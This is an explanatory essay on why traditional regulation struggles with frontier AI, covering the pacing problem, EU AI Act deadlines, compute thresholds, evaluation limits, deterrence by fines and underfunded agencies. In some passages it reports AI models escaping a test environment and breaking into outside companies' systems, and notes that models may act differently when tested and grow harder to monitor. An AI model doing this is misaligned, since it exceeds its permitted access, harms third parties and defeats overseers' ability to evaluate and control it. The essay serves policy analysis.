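# Why Traditional Regulation Struggles with Frontier AI: Expertise, Capture, Jurisdiction and the Arms Race

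## What a regulator needs in order to work

In traditional regulation, a legislature or agency sets binding rules and officials check that companies follow them. Companies that don't can be penalised or refused permission to sell. Governments regulate medicines, food, aircraft and banks this way. Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single such model can write software, summarise case law and discuss a diagnosis. A few companies build these models, and governments have been trying to regulate them in the traditional way, with limited success so far. The reasons are easier to see by comparison with a case where traditional regulation works.

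A regulator sets a standard, gathers information about the firms or products the standard covers, checks whether they comply, and imposes a penalty if they do not. Drug approval in the United States shows each step.

### How a drug gets approved

Congress set the standard. The federal code's section on *New drugs*, published by govinfo, forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and added evidence of effectiveness in 1962. Since then, as a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw explains, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to refuse or withdraw approval for any drug that lacks "substantial evidence" that it works.

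A regulator gets its information from the company. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a patient guide to drug review, a drug application has to include every study and analysis, from preclinical work to the last human trials, along with any data from studies abroad. Those last trials typically involve several hundred to about 3,000 people, according to the FDA's outline of the process, and the agency then has 60 days just to decide whether to accept the application for review.

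A medical officer and a statistician then review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and supervisors in each discipline check their work. Inspectors visit the trial sites to look for data that someone has invented, altered or withheld. The agency also inspects the factory. The team has 6 to 10 months to review a complete application, and a senior official makes the decision.

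The usual penalty is that the agency refuses to approve the drug. The company gets a letter instead of an approval, the agency may ask for more studies, and the drug stays off the market in the meantime. The agency can also withdraw an approval later. One ground in the drug statute, as reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), is a misleading label that the company has failed to correct within a reasonable time after written notice.

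This arrangement is strong in large part because the company bears the burden of proof. It has to show that the drug is safe and works, so an agency in doubt can withhold approval and wait for better evidence without having to prove that the drug is dangerous.

### Three kinds of rule

Drug approval is mostly a rule about results, but regulators can also use other kinds of rules. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern: planning, operations, or output.

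A rule can prescribe a method, set a result or require a firm to manage its own risks. A rule that prescribes a method might make a factory fit a particular device to control its pollution, even if something cheaper would work. A rule that sets a result might limit workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and leave the employer to work out how to meet the limit. The US Department of Agriculture has applied the third kind of rule to meat and poultry plants since 1996, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant must list what could go wrong at every stage of processing, find the points at which it can control each hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records. The plant chooses the limits and procedures and does not need approval for its plan in advance, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their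 own samples.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best kind of regulation for an industry depends on how easily the government can measure results and how similar the firms are, both to each other and over time. A prescribed method suits similar firms with stable technology, while a limit suits industries whose results can be measured. Where firms differ, the technology keeps changing and results are hard to measure, the third kind has the best case, largely because the other two fit poorly.

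Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in that last group. They note that an AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake because everyone knows what a brake is for. Fixed designs and uniform tests suit general-purpose models badly, because these models have no single job and both the models and their uses change quickly. Coglianese and Crum would have firms plan for risks, test for them and keep people watching, with auditors or officials reviewing the result. They cite some evidence that this approach works elsewhere, including studies that found less foodborne illness after the food-safety rules came in and less toxic air pollution in states that required firms to plan for prevention.

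The regulator still has work to do, though. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to describe the firm's incentives. Let $C_p$ be the firm's cost of studying its risks and writing a plan, and $M$ its net payoff from carrying the plan out. The firm learns $M$ only after planning, so it decides whether to plan based on its expectation, $E(M)$. Without regulation, it plans if $E(M) - C_p > 0$ and then carries out the plan if $M > 0$.

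- If both hold, the firm needs no rule at all.
- If planning looks like a waste of money but the plan would in fact pay, the government need only force the planning. Massachusetts does this with large users of toxic chemicals, which must write a plan to use less but need not follow it. In one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of what they had planned.
- If the firm plans willingly and then finds that $M < 0$, the government has to force the follow-through. A firm that sees this coming has a reason to avoid looking for problems, or to hide what it finds.
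- If neither holds, the government has to enforce both stages. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation.

If an AI developer's own tests gave it a reason to delay a profitable release, it would probably face a negative $M$ and so belong in one of the last two groups. Someone outside the company would then need to be able to tell a serious risk assessment from one written for show.

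### Five conditions

A statute alone does not make any of the four steps happen. In the drug case, they also depend on at least five things that the FDA mostly has and a regulator of frontier AI may not.

1. Knowledge. The FDA's reviewers can read a trial report and judge whether it proves what the company wants it to prove. Behind them stands a science of clinical trials, which gives "safe and effective" a meaning that people can test.
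2. Independence. The applicant badly wants a yes and has money to spend on getting one. The agency has to be able to say no anyway, and the people who write its rules have to be free to write ones that the industry dislikes.
3. Legal reach. A company can run its trials in another country, but it cannot sell to Americans without American approval. The FDA's power follows the sale, and the American market is too valuable for most drug companies to give up.
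4. Speed. A review of 6 to 10 months is bearable because the drug at the end of it is the same drug as at the start. The test itself can last for decades; the effectiveness requirement has stood since 1962.
5. A willing government. Congress wrote the test, pays for much of the staff and puts up with refusals that cost companies a great deal. A government that wanted its drug industry to win a race at any price might not.

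These conditions apply to regulating anything, and a weakness in one tends to weaken the others. An agency that lacks knowledge will rely on the industry for it, which strains the agency's independence. A government that doubts it can regulate foreign rivals may become less willing to restrain the firms it does control.

### Regulating use and regulating development

"Frontier" is a relative term, which creates a problem for legislators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that many proposals impose extra duties on models that exceed a threshold for some characteristic, while the frontier keeps moving. It argues for regulating firms rather than models. The case for treating these systems separately from other AI is that their abilities are broad and improve quickly, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues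 raises new problems for global safety and security.

Much AI regulation does not concern the frontier. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) distinguishes the use of AI within a country, in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, from the development of ever more capable models. Rules on use are feasible and already under way, and Koonin does not dispute them. They can rely on existing supervisors and laws. A bank that uses software to decide on loans still has the same supervisor and must follow the same law against discrimination, and a person it wrongly refuses can be found and compensated.

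Frontier AI development lacks most of these supports. The FDA approves a drug for its *intended use* in a defined group of patients, and that use determines which trials to run and what counts as success. A frontier model has no intended use in this sense, because its developer does not know everything that customers will do with it or everything that it can do. A rule that applied only at the point of sale would also come late, because a developer can run a powerful model inside the company for months before selling access, and a thief could take it in that time.

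The two overlap somewhat. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator might require developers to make a chatbot answer requests about self-harm with crisis line details, which is a rule for developers aimed at one use. Narrow rules like that look workable. The obstacles are greatest when a government wants to control how capable a model becomes, or to set what its developer must show before building or releasing it.

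### Where the list of obstacles came from

The main objections to regulating AI predate chatbots. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) responded to the technologist Bill Joy, who wanted humanity to give up research that might lead to machines beyond its control. McGinnis argued that states would not give up a military advantage, that a country that did so alone would hand the advantage to worse ones, and that nobody could verify a treaty, since a nuclear bomb needs large facilities while AI research "can be done in a garage". McGinnis preferred public grants for AI designed to be harmless, with panels of scientists choosing the projects. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) focused on the research itself, which could be discreet (it needs little visible infrastructure), diffuse (the people can be far apart), discrete (they can build the parts separately, without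 coordinating) and opaque (outsiders may be unable to see how the system works). By April 2015 users had made more than 18,000 changes to a single open-source machine-learning library, and people can make such changes anonymously. Scherer contrasted AI's opacity with a car, which has about 30,000 parts but which mechanics understand how to fit together. Scherer also warned that firms could move their research offshore if domestic rules became too intrusive. Koonin restated the case in June 2026, citing problems of verification, national self-interest, and benefits too widespread for any government to keep holding back.

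Scherer was the least pessimistic of the three and has turned out largely right on one point. Although anyone can write code in a dorm room, Scherer expected the biggest advances to come from large, visible companies with money and computing power, which regulators could easily identify. That is what happened at the frontier, though people with few resources may later be able to work with copies of the most capable models. A regulator today therefore generally knows whom to regulate, but it is much less certain that it can understand these companies, keep up with them and prevent them from leaving its jurisdiction.

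### The law in late 2026, and the case for less of it

Existing law varies by jurisdiction. The EU's 2024 AI Act binds the providers of general-purpose models and many users of AI. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no power to regulate them. In the United States, the binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have frontier laws, while the federal government has a voluntary framework under which developers can share models with its evaluators. Scherer thought that a single state's rules would have little effect on AI as a whole, because the research could easily move elsewhere.

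Some people think this patchwork contains roughly the right amount of law, or too much. Winter and Bullock, who expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate well, cite the libertarian writer Adam Thierer as an example in *Radical Optionality*. Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", under which the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. In Europe, Mario Draghi's review of competitiveness urged the EU to focus on closing its innovation gap. Nay and Paredes (2025), in *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, want agencies to hire more technologists, partly so that officials grow comfortable with relaxing rules that no longer fit. Both work for the AI company Norm Ai, and Paredes is a former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

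For people who hold this view, a missing rule may be a sensible decision, and counting it as a failure of regulation assumes the point in dispute. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disagrees, at least where the argument rests on national security, and argues that governments do not become safer by stripping away safeguards to get ahead of a rival. The dispute is partly about values and partly about how large the risks are. The five conditions still matter under the lighter approach, because even Thierer's government would have existing laws to enforce, and to enforce them against a developer it would need to find out what the model had done and why.

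## Laws that change more slowly than the technology

A frontier model may be surpassed in less time than the FDA takes to review a drug. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the law that governs it.

Regulation lags partly because rules take a long time to write, even when their subject doesn't change. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how US rulemaking has come to include cost-benefit studies, environmental assessments and layers of executive review, while agency lawyers rewrite drafts to withstand possible lawsuits. Administrative lawyers call the result ossification. A form of online deception may have changed by the time a rule against it takes effect.

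A law can also become outdated by covering too much. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to catch people who broke into sensitive computer systems, and in 1996 extended it to almost any machine on the internet. Once computers were common in offices, prosecutors could treat a breach of an employer's computer policy as a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not narrow the statute until 2021.

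Starting earlier does not simply solve this, because nobody can foresee the harm a technology will do while it is young and easy to change. By the time the harm is plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge of Aston University set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He advised keeping technologies flexible and introducing them in small steps, so that society could learn from its mistakes while the damage was still small. Much of the disagreement about frontier AI is over whether the damage would stay small.

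### The EU AI Act by date

According to The Indian Express, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to deal with things like facial recognition software. Lawmakers later had to revise it to cover general-purpose models.

| Date | The AI Act | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | Facial recognition is a typical concern; ChatGPT does not exist |
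| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | Chatbots write text and answer questions on most subjects |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Much the same, though OpenAI is about to release o1, which works through a problem at length before answering |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Several companies have reasoning models like o1 |
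| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some have broken into outside companies' systems |

Erben, Negele and colleagues were advising the European Commission on how to apply the EU AI Act when reasoning models arrived. They write in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said in September 2026 that when lawmakers adopted the Act, they "couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do".

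Agents exposed a gap in the Act. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act on the break-in. The drafters had assumed, reasonably at the time, that any harm would come after a model was put on the market.

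Enforcement did begin on schedule. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, which enforces these duties for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, more than five years after the law was proposed, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

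The delayed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on credit. Most of them were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to postpone them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and was the first formal set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and AI built into products such as toys and medical devices has until August 2028. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030.

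According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, so companies had no settled way to show that they complied. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* reports that the Commission had also missed its own February 2026 date for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and that member states were struggling to appoint enforcers.

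The delay seems to owe more to slow administration, and to a worry that regulation was hurting European companies, than to the speed of AI. The postponed rules mostly concern particular uses of AI, which are easier to regulate, while the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. The same Omnibus also bans apps that make fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026. That is barely a year after the Commission proposed the package, which suggests that the EU can legislate fairly quickly against a specific and obvious harm.

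### Counting the computation

The EU needed to identify which general-purpose models should carry extra duties before they did any harm, so it set a threshold for the compute used in training. The AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic (European Commission, 2025). The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's frontier law, SB 53, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations.

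Compute has advantages as a test. It tends to rise with capability, and it is so expensive that a threshold mostly affects rich companies. Developers can also predict it before there is a model to examine. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the final training run begins, a developer knows whether the model will cross the threshold.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Suppose that a capability now takes $k$ times the threshold $T$ to train, and that better methods cut the computation it needs $g$-fold each year. After $t$ years the capability takes

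$$\frac{kT}{g^t}$$

operations. That amount falls to the threshold when $g^t = k$, so

$$t = \frac{\log k}{\log g}.$$

With $g = 3$ and $k = 10$, this comes to about 2.1 years. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, a developer could build a model with the same ability about two years later while staying under the threshold.

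The answer depends heavily on $g$. If $g$ is 2, the capability takes 3.3 years to fall below the threshold, about as long as the AI Act took from proposal to adoption. If $g$ is 10, it takes one year. The true value is hard to determine and may differ between capabilities. Erben and colleagues say that measuring it by experiment is prohibitively expensive, and suggest that the enforcement authority could pay for its own studies.

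Computing done after training makes the count even less informative. A reasoning model gives better answers when it spends longer on each question, and none of that computation is part of training. Two models could have used the same $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations in training, just under the EU's threshold, and one could be far more capable because its developer lets it work a hundred times longer on a hard problem. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, so regulators must decide how much of the older model's computation to include in the new model's total. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to a model's training, with specific exclusions, but they warn that every definition gives companies a reason to design around it.

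The opposite problem is that a fixed threshold catches more and more models, including some that are no longer remarkable, because the biggest companies keep training with more computation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass $10^{25}$ in the following months.

These two problems call for opposite corrections. To keep covering the same capability for three years with $g = 3$, the EU would have to lower its threshold 27-fold, to about $4 \times 10^{23}$, and would then supervise a great many models. To keep covering only the most advanced models, it would have to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues prefer to raise it to $10^{26}$ and use it to pick out the top 10 to 20 models, because the regulator can examine only so many properly. That seems sensible for spotting new dangers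 as they appear, but it does little about an old danger once models below the threshold can pose it.

### A bill drafted in weeks and stalled for months

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that it was too dangerous to release to the public. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, read the warning and crossed the floor to talk to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI. The two soon drafted a bill that would require safety tests of AI models.

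On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that trade unions and consumer groups quickly objected to its preemption clause, which would override some state AI laws for three years. The Democrat Ted Lieu, who had led the House's AI task force with Obernolte, was among those who said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks.

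Committee rules slowed the draft further. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it covered so many subjects that as many as eight committees could have claimed part of it. The sponsors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The sponsors put the safety rules for frontier models in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It went to a different committee, which had not held a hearing on it by mid-September.

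The House was then about to leave until after the November elections. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, while 107 Democrats asked him to cancel the recess. Trahan said that some members had wanted to wait for the elections and that others did not want to restrain an industry that President Trump wanted free of regulation. Companies also lobbied heavily. The bill was still not law in early December.

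The drafting took about two months, which is quick for a text of that length. Nearly all the delay came afterwards, from the way Congress divides its work among committees and from members who did not want the bill or did not want it yet. A faster procedure would have helped with the committees, but probably not with the reluctant members.

The executive branch moved sooner: in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, treat this as a stopgap. They argue that stretching laws made for other purposes to fit a new technology builds up a "regulatory debt" that makes later rules harder to get right, and they want Congress to set up a new expert agency.

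Dickinson takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that legislators should mostly leave new technology alone, because fraud is still fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses, and courts can apply broad old principles to new facts faster than Congress can write new rules. This works well when somebody has suffered a loss and can name who caused it. It is less reassuring for the harms from frontier AI that worry people most, because courts normally award damages after the harm is done, and some of those harms might be too large for any company to pay for.

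### Leaving the detail to quicker bodies

Legislators can also put general duties in the statute and leave the detail to codes, guidelines and expert panels. Dickinson explains the choice with traffic law. A speed limit is a rule, clear to follow but hard to set correctly in advance. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which is easy to write but leaves the difficult decisions to whoever applies it. In the AI Act, the $10^{25}$ threshold is a rule, while the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is closer to a standard.

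The standard has aged better. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* argues that the EU designed the Act for this kind of acceleration, and notes that the text already lists the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities among the things that can make a model risky. Mythos fits that description, so the Act did not need to be amended to cover it. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to the model, a precaution the EU's guidance also suggests. But Anthropic said it did this to prevent misuse and give defenders time, so the decision may be weak evidence of the law's effect.

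The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply. Meta refused eight days after the code was published. According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a company that refuses has to prove its compliance another way and can expect stricter checks.

Officials can update how the code works without going back to Parliament. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office met the companies that had signed and discussed how they should monitor a model after release. It explained that evidence of how people use the model can form part of the risk assessment alongside pre-launch tests, as Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports. The office published its account on 3 August. This was fast compared with the eight months the Omnibus took, mostly to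 move some dates.

The drawback is that officials and the companies they regulate settle such points in meetings that few outsiders follow. Dickinson cites an old worry among administrative lawyers that agencies become less accountable when they replace formal rules with informal guidance. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted by the European Parliament and Council, goes a little way towards addressing this by requiring the Commission to assess whether the codes cover the Act's duties and publish its conclusions.

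Delegated work can also be late. Parliament had already passed the high-risk rules, but they were delayed because the delegated standards were not ready. The Commission did not appoint the Act's scientific panel of 60 experts until June 2026, two years after the EU adopted the law, and the AI Office was still short of staff.

The compute threshold is probably the fairest test of whether the law can keep up, because the Act lets the Commission change the number as technology develops. Erben and colleagues recommended a review twice a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. The following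 April, four months before enforcement began, the threshold was still the one negotiators had settled on in 2023, and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, which would cover a model that has a dangerous ability but took little compute to train. To use that power, officials first have to find out that the model has the ability, possibly without any notice from its developer.

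## What officials do not know and why it is hard to learn

If an unreleased model has a dangerous ability, the developer's staff may be the only people who know. Economists call this information asymmetry. Every regulator faces some of it, since a factory manager knows more about the factory than the inspector does, but the expertise gap is wider than usual in frontier AI. The gap has three parts, which need different remedies.

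Officials lack some information because companies keep it to themselves. A developer knows how it trained a model and on what data, what its internal tests found, which problems it noticed but did not fix, and what its unreleased models can do. Officials learn these things only if the company or one of its employees tells them. A law that requires disclosure can, at least in principle, get them much of this information.

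Officials could also find out much themselves if they had the staff, the equipment and access to the models. Without those, disclosure helps less than it seems to, because a regulator could receive a thousand pages of test results and not notice that the company had left out the most worrying test. Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* quotes a warning that regulators need "some real experts, in order to understand what companies are telling them".

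The rest of the gap is what nobody, including the developer, knows. Engineers choose the data and the training method, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Researchers can trace some of what goes on inside, but they can't tell from the numbers everything the model can do or how it will act in a new situation.

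The break-ins of 2026 showed that developers can miss dangerous behaviour in their own models. OpenAI had full access to its models but did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had also entered outside organisations' systems without permission during tests, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports. Regulators could not have learned of this behaviour in advance through a disclosure rule, because the companies did not expect it themselves.

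Officials can regulate something without knowing how it works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing quite how they worked, and the FDA can approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown because trials directly measure what happens to patients. Officials could regulate frontier AI in the same way if tests of models were as informative as drug trials.

### Why passing a test proves little

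Suppose that an evaluator runs $n$ separate tests and the model does nothing harmful in any of them. If the true chance of harm on each use is $q$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-q)^n$. When $q = 3/n$, this comes to about 5%, so a clean record can rule out harm rates above roughly

$$q = \frac{3}{n}$$

but not rates below it. After 10,000 clean tests, the model could still do harm 3 times in every 10,000 uses. If customers sent it 100 million requests a day, that would be 30,000 harmful responses a day.

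Drug trials have the same weakness. A trial with 3,000 people can easily miss a side effect that occurs in one patient in 5,000, and doctors discover such effects only once the drug is on sale. But the people in a trial resemble those who will later take the drug, and patients don't try to trigger side effects. Some users of AI models, however, search for requests that get past the safeguards, and they can share what they find. The calculation above assumes that tests of a model are a fair sample of its later use, which is unlikely.

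Tests for dangerous abilities are hard to interpret. If a model fails to write working attack software, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions. The same model might succeed with better instructions, a search tool, more time or a little extra training. The result is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

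Agents add to the difficulty because they take many steps and can make a mistake at any of them. US government researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and use it to set national standards. The Associated Press points out in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that no comparable standard process exists for agents, even for a job as simple as booking a flight. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the news agency that earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that check despite a serious mistake along the way, such as sending the traveller's passport details to the wrong company.

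A failed safety test is much better evidence than a passed one. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it clearly has that ability, and a regulator has evidence to act on. This makes tests worth running, but a pass mostly shows that the evaluators, with the methods and time they had, found no problem.

Companies also decide what counts as passing a safety test. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that access to models is necessary but not enough, because developers choose what "safe" means, which results are enough to show it and when to stop testing. Suppose two companies both report that their models give "no significant help" to someone trying to make a poison. One may have compared its model with a search engine and stopped after 50 attempts, while the other used a chemistry graduate as the comparison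 and stopped after 5,000. An official who saw only the conclusions would think the models were equally safe. No rule makes companies disclose these choices as decisions, and Martino Lena wants a public list of categories that would make them visible.

Unclear test results matter more under the AI Act than under drug law, which lets the FDA withhold approval when in doubt. The AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer can release the model, and officials who want to restrict it must then justify the restriction.

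### Fines and the chance of getting caught

Officials who can't tell whether a company has broken a rule can't punish it reliably, and the company may plan on that basis. Economists have described the resulting incentive with the same simple condition since Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. Let $p$ be the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a breach, $F$ the fine, and $G$ what the company gains from the breach. A company that cares only about money will obey if

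$$pF \geq G.$$

For model providers, the AI Act's maximum fine $F$ is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some news reports give 7%, but Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains that the 7% maximum applies to prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation.

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. By skipping some required safety tests, it could release a model two months early and earn an extra €150 million. The fine deters it only if the chance of having to pay the full amount is at least 150/600, or 25%.

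Whether $p$ reaches 25% depends on what officials know. To punish the company, they must obtain evidence of the missing tests, recognise what it means and then prove the breach. Suppose the chances of the three steps are 50%, 50% and 40%. Their product, $p$, is 10% and the expected fine is €60 million, so breaking the rule pays. If the agency hired experts who always recognised the evidence and raised the chance of proving the breach to 60%, $p$ would be 30%. The expected fine would then be €180 million, and the company would do better to run the tests.

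Raising the fine could have the same effect, but with $p$ at 10%, it would need to be €1.5 billion, or 7.5% of turnover, which is more than the Act allows even for prohibited practices. If the early release were worth more than €600 million, the 3% maximum would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught.

Young companies are harder to deter with fines. If a company's turnover is below €500 million, 3% of it is less than €15 million, so the Commission can fine the company at most €15 million. A start-up with few sales might be trying to raise €2 billion from investors on the strength of its next model, and a €15 million fine would hardly affect its decision.

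Actual fines may also be lower than the maximum. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, officials must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce, cancel or increase the fine. A company that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model faces the same maximum fine.

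The condition leaves out some pressures that favour the regulator. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost far more than any fine. Lawsuits, lost customers and resignations can hurt too, and many people at these companies want to follow safety rules for their own sake. But these pressures also depend on somebody finding out what happened. Much of what governments know about the 2026 break-ins comes from the companies' own disclosures. A regulator that relies on disclosure has to be careful about how it punishes what it learns, because heavy penalties for every honest report would give the next company a reason to look less closely for problems.

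### Three agencies compared

Three public bodies do most of the work of finding out what Western frontier models can do.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI (United States) | AI Office's frontier unit (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year | No separate figure; the whole AI Office started with €46.5 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team under an acting director | 36 people when its powers began in August 2026 |
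| Legal powers | None over developers | None over developers | Can demand information, evaluate models and order corrections; the Commission can fine |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it, with fines for refusal |

The British figures come from a September 2026 column in Mint, which calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier models. The EU staff figure comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

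The EU unit has the strongest powers but few staff. Around ten companies have the most advanced models, so the unit has three or four officials for each. The FDA assigns a larger team to a single drug application. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the research group Pour Demain has called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, but Politis reports that the frontier unit will share them with the unit that handles compliance.

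Pay is one reason regulators are short of technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in 2025 the office was advertising jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. Those are good salaries in most fields, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. EU pay scales are rigid, so managers have little room to offer an unusually useful candidate more.

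EU recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and managers feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although no written rule seems to require it. Many Europeans with the right skills have moved to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The frontier unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to the Croatian news site tportal. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecoms policy, but no direct background in AI safety. Simon Möller, who came from Google, leads on the technical side.

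CAISI's difficulties are more political. Its director Collin Burns left in April 2026 after less than a week. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions reports that the administration forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which it was then in a dispute with. If those reports are right, the agency lost a director who had the knowledge it needed, and lost him because of his experience at a frontier developer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, though an official told reporters that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The agency has since stopped publishing its research, and the White House has asked the agency's staff to report to it informally.

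CAISI also has little money. Its annual budget would pay for ten experts from the top companies at $1 million each, with nothing left for computers. In June, Representative Obernolte proposed giving the agency $20 million a year. He then offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he also tried to remove a cap on how many technical experts the agency could hire, and withdrew that proposal too.

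The federal government does have other experts. An executive order of June 2026 brought in the National Security Agency (NSA), which has deep knowledge of computer security, to help run classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. Developers who take part give the government access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so they do little to help a regulator worried about biological weapons or loss of control.

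### Borrowed access and borrowed computers

Even a well-staffed agency needs access to the models it evaluates. An evaluator with the same access as a customer can only send requests to a model and read the replies. To find out what the model could do without its safeguards, or whether a little extra training would make it dangerous, the evaluator needs the company to grant more access to the system. Christoph notes that the AI Office can also ask for access to the source code. The British and American agencies depend on what a company is willing to give them.

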